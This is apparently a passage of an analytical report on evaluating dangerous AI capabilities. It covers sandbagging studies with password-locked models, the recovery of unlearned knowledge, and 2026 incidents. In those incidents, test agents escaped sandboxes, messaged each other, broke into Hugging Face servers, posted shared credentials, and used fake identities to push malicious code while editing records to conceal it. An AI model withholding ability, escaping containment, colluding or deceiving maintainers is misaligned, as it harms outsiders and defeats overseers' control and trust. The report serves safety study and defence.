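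Zero Energy had automated security software but no people or AI systems watching for an attack, so the models could experiment for hours without anyone responding. On a monitored network, each failed experiment might raise an alarm. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so, a model would have only about a 5% chance of failing 300 times unnoticed. A stealthier model would do better, but AISI's test didn't measure stealth, or whether the models could keep their access and do damage with it.

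Other features made the network easier to attack. AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. But the attack was also made harder because the models had no internet access and the network was small, with no real users to deceive, no cloud services and none of the neglected old machines that many companies still run. It isn't obvious whether an average company would be easier or harder to break into.

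Tests on real software remove some of this doubt. In Irregular's FrontierCyber, models try to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none in the top category. Its higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the human estimates of difficulty only roughly match how difficult the challenges are for a model.

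Real harm also requires somebody to use the capability. The public can't get the version that AISI tested, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards and vets people who want fewer restrictions on security work. But lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes trials in which people had eight hours and the leading chatbots of August 2025 to solve hacking-competition problems. Even participants with some security background found the problems very hard. People with no security expertise can now solve all of them with AI agents.

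RAND adds that testing only attacks leaves out how AI helps defenders. A company could use the same model to find the router mistake before an attacker does. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulations, which would show whether a model can still take over a network with those defences in place.

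## Can inspection find a capability that a model does not show?

A model that fails a test for a dangerous capability may lack the capability, or it may have it but not show it because of its training, because it refuses, or because it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Inspecting the model might reveal a capability that the test missed, but if inspection also finds nothing, the developer still doesn't know whether the model has the capability. Researchers have therefore built models whose true abilities they know and used them to check which methods work.

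### Models with a password

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model. The researchers could measure a model's true ability by supplying the password, then see how much of that ability they could recover without it. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, score such attempts by how much of the gap they close:

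R = (accuracy after the attempt − locked accuracy) / (unlocked accuracy − locked accuracy).

If a model exploits 10% of a set of flaws when locked and 60% with the password, a method that gets it to 50% has an R of 0.8.

On tasks that call for long answers, such as programming and maths, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed well short of their true ability. Fine-tuning on expert demonstrations could therefore underestimate a model that writes better exploits than any expert its developer can hire.

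Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where an evaluator has no demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the programming ability but did much worse on maths, where the locked models were imitating a model so weak that they rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared more methods and added models protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations. Methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective on password-locked models, according to a summary of the paper in *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026). Tan and colleagues report that activation steering, which pushes a model's activations in a chosen direction as it runs, largely failed on the circuit-broken models.

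A later test of those models gives a different ranking. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several methods on two password-locked and two circuit-broken versions of Mistral, an open model. Prefilling, one of these methods, means writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The table gives the accuracy of both models of each type.

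| Method | Password-locked | Circuit-broken |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 57%, 50% | 61%, 25% |
| Five examples in the prompt | 58%, 51% | 27%, 28% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28%, 18% | 58%, 29% |
| Fine-tuning a LoRA adapter | 39%, 21% | 55%, 34% |

The two prompting methods easily beat fine-tuning on the password-locked models, while no method was best on both circuit-broken models. Fine-tuning results varied a lot from run to run, so the two studies may disagree partly because they set up fine-tuning differently. An evaluator who relied on one method could have underestimated some of these models by 30 points or more, so it is safer to try several and use the best result.

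### The auditing game

All these researchers knew that their models were hiding something. An auditor of a real model doesn't know this, and has to avoid mistaking a model that is bad at a task for one that is withholding ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that AISI ran to test whether auditors can tell the difference. One team prepared five models, two of which withheld ability on at least one test. The other three were ordinary models, though the team had given two of them odd habits as distractions. A second team had to work out which models were withholding ability. It could compare them with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that it knew to be honest.

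| Round | Methods available | Withholding models caught | Ordinary models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice game, simpler models | Reading transcripts, prompting | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Main game, first phase | The same, plus probes | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Main game, second phase | The same, plus fine-tuning | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

These fractions are unreliable as error rates. A method that catches one model out of two could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The auditors also probably exaggerated their suspicions, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if they were at least 90% confident. How the auditors went wrong is more informative than the fractions.

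Cedar, the model the auditors missed in the first phase, underperformed on many tasks by imitating Llama 3.1 8B, so it made the kind of mistakes a real weak model makes. After up to 160 person-hours of work, the auditors concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models that should be deployed. They were 95% confident that another model, Yew, was sandbagging. Yew was actually a copy of the honest comparison model with extra layers that did nothing, and the auditors had expected better performance from a model of its apparent size. Prompting also misled them, because ordinary models improved with new prompts too, including some unrelated to the task.

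Probes might have done better, but the game didn't score them separately. The auditors trained linear probes to detect when a model had been instructed to be dishonest, then applied them to the tests. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tasks and lower when the game's organisers later supplied its password. But the probes showed nothing useful about Oak, the other withholding model, and they gave high scores to an ordinary model because it habitually used double negatives. A second ordinary model also looked suspicious until a larger set of everyday conversations provided a better baseline. The auditors saw the signal for Cedar but didn't trust it enough to act on it.

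In the second phase, they fine-tuned models on a single correct demonstration of a task. Cedar improved so much that their confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking task, and their confidence that Oak was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. After the game, the same method raised Oak's score on that task by about 35 percentage points. The method had therefore fully elicited the hidden capabilities of both sandbagging models.

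Fine-tuning sometimes improved ordinary models too. One gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the honest comparison model gained 10 points on a test of reasoning. It is therefore hard to tell from fine-tuning whether a model was holding back or had just not been prompted well. This hardly matters to a developer that only wants to know what a model can do, because an attacker could exploit either kind of hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it.

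The choice of demonstration did matter. Training Cedar on a science question improved its hacking score by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on hacking, and its hacking score did not improve after demonstrations of reasoning or ordinary programming. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help with either model.

### What unlearning leaves behind

Unlearning can conceal hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested how often this happens. They used eight unlearning methods to remove biological knowledge from Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions of the model for each method. Adding one published model gave them 65 models to test. They then tried to recover the knowledge in 11 ways. Five were searches for prompts that would reveal it, and six were tampering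 attacks, which change a model's activations or weights.

The table shows scores on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gets 25%, for the best version from four of the methods.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
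| Random misdirection (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation rerouting would have looked almost completely successful to someone who could only write prompts. Yet fine-tuning with at most 16 steps and 128 examples restored nearly all the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were never trained on the hazardous material, still resisted fine-tuning after thousands of steps. It is therefore very unlikely that 16 steps taught the unlearned models the biology from scratch, and most of the knowledge must still have been there. TAR is the exception, but it badly damaged the model, whose score on a conversation test fell from 78% to 12%.

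Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could predict how well untried prompts would work. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. When compared with prompt attacks that AISI had developed and kept from most of the team, it did so on 60 of the 65. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what a clever prompt might bring out, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

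Other forms of tampering, such as small changes to activations, better predicted which models would be more vulnerable to prompts. Adding tampering results to a forecast based on four predictors modestly raised its correlation with the worst prompt attack, from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models came from the same original, and most were successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would.

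Later work mostly agrees that unlearning hides more knowledge than it removes. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, concludes that no existing method reliably matches retraining a model without the unwanted material. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that models could score zero on supposedly forgotten material and still be fully restorable. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports some progress. It finds that a new addition to the training left less knowledge for an attacker to recover, even though the models it compares had nearly identical scores after unlearning and before the attack.

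### How natural are the locks?

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a model that was not deliberately locked might not show a skill for reasons that depend on context in much more complicated ways than a password does. They had also trained most of their models to be especially good at the task before hiding the skill, which may have made it easier to recover. And they added the locks at the end of training, when changes tend to be superficial. To check how much the timing mattered, they trained tiny models with the lock from the start. Unlocking those took two to four times as many demonstrations, but the number was still small.

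In other ways the artificial models may be harder to catch than natural ones. Cedar learned directly when to underperform, so it never had to work this out in text that an auditor could read. A current model that sandbagged on its own would probably have to reason about when and how to do it, and that reasoning might reveal the plan.

A natural model could also resist attempts to elicit its skills. Jang and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to write subtly faulty code whenever it saw signs of a safety test. It normally passed about 65% of the test cases, but only about 20% when it saw those signs. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code did not raise the 20% figure, because the model so rarely tried a good answer. Fine-tuning on good answers from a much smaller model restored its full performance in about 100 steps.

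Leading models can already reason about holding back in this way if they learn enough about how their developers are training them. According to Jang and colleagues, the main thing they lack is the tendency to act on this reasoning.

Combining the two kinds of training may work even when the evaluators' best demonstrations are poor. In *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models that withheld their capabilities on a weaker model's answers, then used reinforcement learning. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* reports that this recovered between 88% and 99% of full performance, even with a very weak supervisor. But it depended on the models being unable to tell training from real use. A model that could tell might do its best in training and underperform again afterwards. That is a serious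 problem for anyone who wants good work from the model, but it should be a smaller one for an evaluator, who can look at the scores from training.

A method's success on a password-locked model is therefore only moderate evidence that it would work on a model that hides a skill strategically, but its failure is a strong reason to doubt that it would. The unlearning results apply more directly to real models, because developers use unlearning to try to make those models safe.

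### Finding that something is hidden, and finding out how much

Some of these studies suggest that inspection can flag a withheld capability. The probes responded to Cedar, and Niyigaba and colleagues found a different indicator in four models that they had prompted to underperform. They studied attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, and grouped heads whose activations varied together. When the models underperformed, the connections within these groups weakened in all 16 comparisons, by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. Rewording a prompt that asked for honest answers changed these connections by at most 0.24 points.

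Flags like these are not yet reliable. Adding random noise to the weights temporarily improved Jang and colleagues' locked model, presumably by disrupting the lock before it disrupted the skill. The best noisy versions of the auditing game models scored on average 9% higher where the model was withholding and 4% higher where it wasn't, a difference too small to rely on.

It is even harder to work out how much skill a flagged model is not showing. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, the internal sign, weakened connections, was about equally strong in Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, and which model changed more depended on how the researchers grouped the heads. Yet the best elicitation method recovered much more ability in Qwen, raising its general knowledge score by 49 points, compared with 16 for GPT-OSS.

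The best evidence that inspection can measure hidden ability comes from *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026). It measures how much unlearning has changed a model's internal handling of a topic, then retrains the model to see how much knowledge returns. Across 11 versions of a Llama model, the amount of internal change and the amount of knowledge recovered had a rank correlation of 0.65. The versions that had changed most on the hazardous topic, without changing much elsewhere, recovered a lot of accuracy, about 27 and 30 percentage points in two cases. An internal measurement can therefore help to rank models by how much hidden knowledge they retain. But the researchers had to recover the knowledge to establish this, and they don't regard the measurement as proof that knowledge has been removed.

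Gekhman and colleagues' hidden-knowledge score is another partial exception, but it measures how well a model recognises correct answers, not how well it can produce them.

Editing a model's activations comes closer to measuring ability, though it is a form of elicitation. Tan and colleagues found a direction in the activations that separated honest runs from withholding ones. At a single layer, they reset the activations along this direction to their honest value and had the model answer questions. The edit closed at least 70% of the gap in 28 of 33 runs, with a median R of 0.96, but failed on all 15 circuit-broken models. It also requires examples of the model behaving honestly, which an auditor without the password may not have.

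Inspection has thus given warnings and rough rankings, but every measurement of how well a model could perform a withheld task has come from having it perform that task or a proxy for it. Suppose a probe flags the developer's model whenever a test involves exploits. The hidden skill might be enough to crash a toy program or to take over a company's network. Fine-tuning the model on harmless programming may bring the skill out if it withholds as broadly as Cedar did. If it withholds as narrowly as Oak, the developer will need to train it on working exploits and then test how good the exploits it writes are.

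## What harm has come from eliciting dangerous capabilities?

Measuring a withheld skill may require training a model on working exploits, which leaves the developer with a more dangerous model. The developer also has to run that model somewhere and store its output. In July 2026, hacking tests at OpenAI and AISI led models to act against people and companies unconnected to the tests. Both organisations have published detailed accounts, so these accidents are much better documented than the other hazards of elicitation.

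### OpenAI's models at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test was ExploitGym, the set of 898 real flaws that Epoch uses in its index. An agent, a model that works with tools over many steps, must exploit a flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size that it never intended to release. To find out the most the models could do, it reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. They had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a shared service inside OpenAI's network.

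From July 8, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet. They also used it to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other organisations, might be storing solutions to ExploitGym, and they broke in to look for them. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran their own commands on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They got from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

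The agents took credentials for many of Hugging Face's internal systems and copied some private data into public datasets. They also proposed a change to the company's code, but the change never reached its live systems. In updates to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed login details for four accounts on other services. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customers. Hugging Face's staff had to contain the intrusion, replace credentials and work out what had happened.

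Breaking into Hugging Face couldn't have raised the agents' scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already worked out the hidden text from ExploitGym's published code. They kept going because the published version of the test also checks whether an agent exploited the intended flaw. OpenAI's version didn't include this check. A score obtained by cheating doesn't measure exploit-writing ability, although the break-in itself is strong evidence of hacking ability.

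OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Exchanged messages and reached the internet during training | One team noticed, but the significance escaped the people who later led the response |
| June 27 | Scanned the research network during ExploitGym | On-call staff investigated and advised that the run didn't need to stop |
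| July 4–5 | Overloaded the package service, which they had controlled since late June | Took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 8–13 | Reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | Didn't notice |
| July 17 | – | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | Received an alert, stopped the test and traced the Hugging Face intrusion to its own agents |

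OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run it on these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This probably overstates how well the software would have worked at the time, because OpenAI had improved its detection of the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident before making the estimate.

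### Hard tasks and large budgets

Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Some of the 198 may be impossible. The designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the flaws don't allow the required attack, but OpenAI's models had never solved only 22%. Either the estimate was too high or some of the 700 recorded solutions weren't genuine.

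Evaluators need some unsolved tasks to measure how far a new model surpasses earlier ones, so they can't remove them all as a precaution. They can check that someone has solved each task by the intended route when the task is a simulated network with a planted weakness, but not when models must find unknown flaws in real software, because nobody knows in advance whether any exist.

Agents also became more likely to join the message exchange as OpenAI let them reason for longer. OpenAI had let some of them reason far more than its products allow, for the same reason that AISI uses large budgets. Difficult tasks and long attempts, both features of thorough elicitation, therefore led to the incident.

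Some agents read the messages, concluded that the others were breaking into real systems and refused to join them. Another hesitated to run code at Hugging Face because its task didn't cover outside systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. When many copies of a model can share what they find, the cautious ones offer little protection. For example, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials and posted them where all the others could use them.

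### AISI's test on the open internet

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two simulated networks using seven models. AISI gave the agents internet access because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools, so no model escaped from the test. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports how many runs involved its own model.

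| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created fake identities and used them to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code.

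AISI's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, although some actions had limited effects. This was partly luck. A member of the public opened some of the code, but suspected it was malicious and used a secure environment. AISI says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that the outcome depended on human vigilance. Even the failed attempts took up the time of people who had not agreed to take part in a government test.

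The rate of 21% (9 of 43) isn't a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort.

AISI's mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond its limits to solve the task. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still acted against outsiders. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that this instruction was necessary for models trained to behave well. Nobody was watching the runs as they happened. The activity began on July 25, and AISI's general security monitoring caught it on July 28. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

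A more charitable explanation is that Mythos 5 thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the evaluation with simulated targets. The model often did reason that the people were simulated, but its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. A sincere belief that the people were simulated therefore can't explain all of the behaviour, and evaluators can't dismiss an attack just because the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

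### The same behaviour on harmless tasks

OpenAI's records suggest that a developer couldn't prevent accidents like these just by never testing its models' hacking ability. On May 8, two months before the Hugging Face intrusion, an agent in an ordinary training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files that it couldn't reach without the internet. It tried to break into the package service to get them, but failed. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing protein database left the first message asking others for help.

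Training then made such behaviour more common. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it copy the original, handed in the copy and received a reward, which made it more likely to do the same again. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems increased over one of the training runs used to produce the research model. Some of this model's training also took place while the message exchange existed.

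A harmless task also led to an incident in Australia. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) after its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. One incident, on June 18, involved a portal run by the agency Services Australia. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026) reports that the agent had been researching public spending on medicines, and that OpenAI took three months to disclose the breach. Australia's prime minister said the agent had reached public and non-public data, according to The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says*.

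A developer that tested its model only on harmless proxy tasks could have had the same accidents, since completing a spreadsheet is itself a harmless task. The accidents happened because a capable agent had tools and a goal it couldn't easily reach, and was weakly contained. Indirect methods that study only build records, weights or the activations from a single forward pass avoid this hazard, because the model never acts.

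Hacking tests still add to the danger. They reward attacks, require the evaluator to switch off some safeguards, and make breaking into something the obvious next step for the agent. The agent with the spreadsheet failed, but the agents in ExploitGym took over dozens of another company's servers.

### What the responses cost

On July 20, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. It then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 26. OpenAI describes the cost and delay as significant but gives no figures for them.

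Some of the resulting work is permanent. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For its Astra models, whose hacking ability it treats with particular caution, it monitors all tool use this way. If the staff on call can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

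Monitoring takes computing power because another model has to read everything the agent writes. If monitoring used a fifth as much computing power as the agent, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy would cost about $202 instead of $168. An evaluator could easily afford that for a dozen runs. For a large developer monitoring all of its reinforcement learning, the extra fifth would be a major expense and would use computing power that could otherwise go to training.

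AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests while several of its teams rebuilt their security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that most evaluation work resumed in the week of October 1, about nine weeks after AISI discovered the incident. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated in February, the length of hacking task that models can complete would grow by more than a third in nine weeks. AISI is a public body whose job is to warn the government about such changes, and the paused tests were among the most relevant to that job.

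Before resuming, AISI restricted internet access, introduced monitoring during tests, and reviewed how it designs evaluations. It now intends to grant internet access only where there is a specific reason. The plan it published in August included extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route, and a rule that safety shouldn't depend on a model choosing to respect its limits. AISI calls this the first phase of its work.

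Restricting internet access also makes the results harder to interpret. AISI had allowed access because real attackers have it. The agents had none on Zero Energy, so the test couldn't show what they would have done with public exploit code or leaked passwords. An evaluator could supply a stored copy of selected websites, but would have to guess which ones an attacker would find useful.

Some of the harm fell on outsiders too. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that the CEO, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to provide $100 million worth of computing resources to help build cyber defences and to release the details of the attack for others to study. OpenAI published a technical report a month later. Such a report helps other companies find the same weaknesses in their own systems, but attackers can read it too. Every hazardous test result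 creates the same problem on a larger scale.

### What a test leaves behind

Tests can cause harm after they end by leaving behind things that an attacker or another model could use. On July 19, 2026, agents using a different OpenAI model found secret keys and code left from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator control of the package service. The next day, staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. AISI also had to work with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there.

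A more serious by-product is the tested model itself. Evaluators often use a version that doesn't refuse, so anyone who stole it wouldn't have to get past its safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI encrypted its research model and restricted access. By July 23 staff had reported that every run using that family of models had been shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still in use. An organisation that can't immediately tell where all its copies are running will also struggle to tell whether one has been stolen. Sharing such models with outside testers adds more places they could be stolen from. This risk still rests on argument, since neither July incident involved the theft of a model.

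Some studies deliberately make a model more dangerous. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous a well-equipped attacker could make the company's gpt-oss models before it released their weights. They used a method they called malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them using reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on competition problems.

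The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its "High" capability level in both areas. They may have been slightly better at biology than other downloadable models, but they didn't substantially extend what such models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

Creating the malicious versions probably added little danger. Anyone could try the same training once the weights were public, and the result was weaker than a model OpenAI already had. Neither reason applies to a leading closed model. If a developer fine-tuned GPT-6.2 Astra to be as good at attacks as possible, it would create a model that no attacker could otherwise obtain, and anyone who stole it would benefit from all the elicitation work. The case for such a study is weakest when the developer has no plan to release the weights and the unmodified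 model already succeeds at the dangerous task.

Transcripts are hazardous because a record of a successful attack shows how to repeat it. The agents in OpenAI's tests found several previously unknown flaws in the package software, which other companies also use. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maker, JFrog, and helped to check the fixes. Until a company installs those fixes, the transcripts are in effect instructions for breaking into its systems. Such tests can improve security if the evaluator reports what the model finds and keeps the transcripts secret until companies have installed the fixes. A transcript that explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous stays hazardous, because biology has no equivalent of a software update.

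Question sets create a similar problem. A private test can include more hazardous material than a public one such as WMDP, but someone has to guard it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face copied a private archive belonging to CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym, and uploaded it, encrypted, to a public dataset. Even if no attacker benefits from such a leak, the test loses value once future models may have been trained on the answers.

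Trials that measure uplift in people could teach participants something dangerous. A trial that finds a large effect has by definition made some participants better at the task. Harmless stand-in tasks reduce the danger, but participants still learn similar skills.

The size of this risk depends on how many people take part and what they learn. Suppose one person in 10,000 would misuse the skill. A trial of 153 people, like the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, gives about half of them access to the model, and the chance that this half includes such a person is less than 1%. A public model with 100 million users would reach about 10,000 such people. If the trial has a reasonable chance of preventing a dangerous release, it is probably worth the risk. Screening participants would reduce the risk, but people who pass a background check may be less like the attackers they are meant to represent.

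### Are better test environments enough?

One reading of the July incidents is that evaluators made avoidable mistakes. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* takes this view of AISI's test, arguing that models don't necessarily go rogue on their own but that testers can easily set them up to attack. It calls restricting internet access the first defence. AISI partly agrees, saying that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree. OpenAI lists more failures, with one credential shared among many runs, no monitoring of the agents' reasoning and warnings that never reached the right people.

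There is also good evidence that small changes help. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often agents doing ExploitGym tasks attacked the surrounding infrastructure. In preliminary experiments, giving the agents the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the rate by a factor of more than 100. Measuring how well an agent writes exploits requires switching off filters that block exploits, but it does not require removing an instruction to leave other people's computers alone, or a monitor that stops the agent if it disobeys. Both organisations had switched off or left out more protection than their measurements required.

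A hundredfold reduction may still not be enough, because evaluators run so many attempts. Suppose that an agent attacks outside systems in one run in 10,000 after the improvement. Ten attempts at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks make 8,980 runs, and the chance of at least one attack is

1 − 0.9999^8,980 ≈ 59%.

The other view is that the danger grows with the ability under test. This is plausible for hacking, because the skill being tested is also the skill a model needs to escape the sandbox. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents escaped through unknown flaws. Its remedy is to use several independent barriers. A model with a 10% chance of getting past each of three barriers has a 0.1% chance of getting past them all. A better model with a 50% chance at each barrier has a 12.5% chance of escaping, so a fivefold increase at each barrier makes escape 125 times as likely.

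The argument that better models will defeat their own tests applies mainly to hacking, and to tests on any subject that give tools to a model skilled at hacking. A model that knows how to make a biological virus more dangerous can't use that knowledge to escape from a computer. Testing it produces hazardous text, which becomes more hazardous as models improve, but the evaluator can control the text by keeping it secret.

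AISI's incident supports this view less well than OpenAI's, because AISI's agents had no barrier to defeat. But it suggests that ability alone isn't the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 are both strong hackers, yet Sol went beyond the test in only one run of 35. The difference may lie in their propensities, although the shared accounts and instructions make the comparison uncertain. AISI (2026) now treats failures of alignment, meaning that a model doesn't reliably act as intended or respect its limits, as a contributing cause alongside the test environment. It adds that environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, which is a safer basis for planning a test.

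Defenders of testing reply that the behaviour would have appeared anyway and that it was better to find it in a test. AISI says it exists to uncover such behaviour. OpenAI calls its incident a "warning shot" and expects other models, including downloadable ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column whose author discloses that a fiancé works at Anthropic, complains that few people seem ready to accept what the incident implies.

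The Australian breach and the spreadsheet task support this reply, because neither involved a request for hacking. The evidence about ordinary use is weaker. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and few customers give a model an impossible task, an enormous budget and no filters. Some of what happened in July might never have happened in ordinary use, or only after models had improved further.

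Evaluators also deserve less credit than the reply implies. OpenAI set out to measure its agents' ability to write exploits, not whether they would attack another company, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. The harm fell on Hugging Face, and OpenAI hadn't asked its permission.

Evaluators can now look for the same behaviour without real targets. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned attacks on software projects in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The test produced this evidence without the model harming anyone. The result also suggests that the problem won't go away on its own as models improve. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing risk, and that risks now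 emerge earlier, while developers are still building their models. A simulation protects outsiders only while the model stays inside it, so evaluators still need a sandbox that the model can't escape.

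## What evidence do developers' safety frameworks and the law accept?

A developer could avoid some accidents like those of July 2026 by not running hacking tests. California's law would probably allow this if the developer published and followed a plan that relied on other evidence. The EU's code of practice would not, because developers who sign it agree to elicit what their most advanced models can do.

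### European and Californian law

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. For this evaluation, the code's Safety & Security Chapter has developers gather "model-independent information", such as published research, incident records, reviews of training data and forecasts of general trends. They must also test the model itself, using methods at least as good as the state of the art, and can't substitute the background information for these tests.

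The standard for elicitation is that evaluators should fine-tune the model and adjust its tools, scaffolding and computing budget to avoid underestimating it. They should also guard against sandbagging and match the elicitation skills of the attackers they are worried about. Redwood Research set a similar condition for drawing conclusions from a failed test.

None of these frameworks or laws requires a developer to have its model carry out a real attack. Question sets, simulations and trials of human uplift all count as evaluations, as do proxy tests where the real material is classified. During development, lighter automated tests are enough at checkpoints the developer chooses, such as a certain amount of training compute. The full assessment comes before the model is released in the EU.

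A developer has fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one whose risks it already understands and has no reason to consider unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other difference, such as in architecture or access to tools, that would increase the risk. The developer then doesn't need the independent evaluators it would normally have to bring in.

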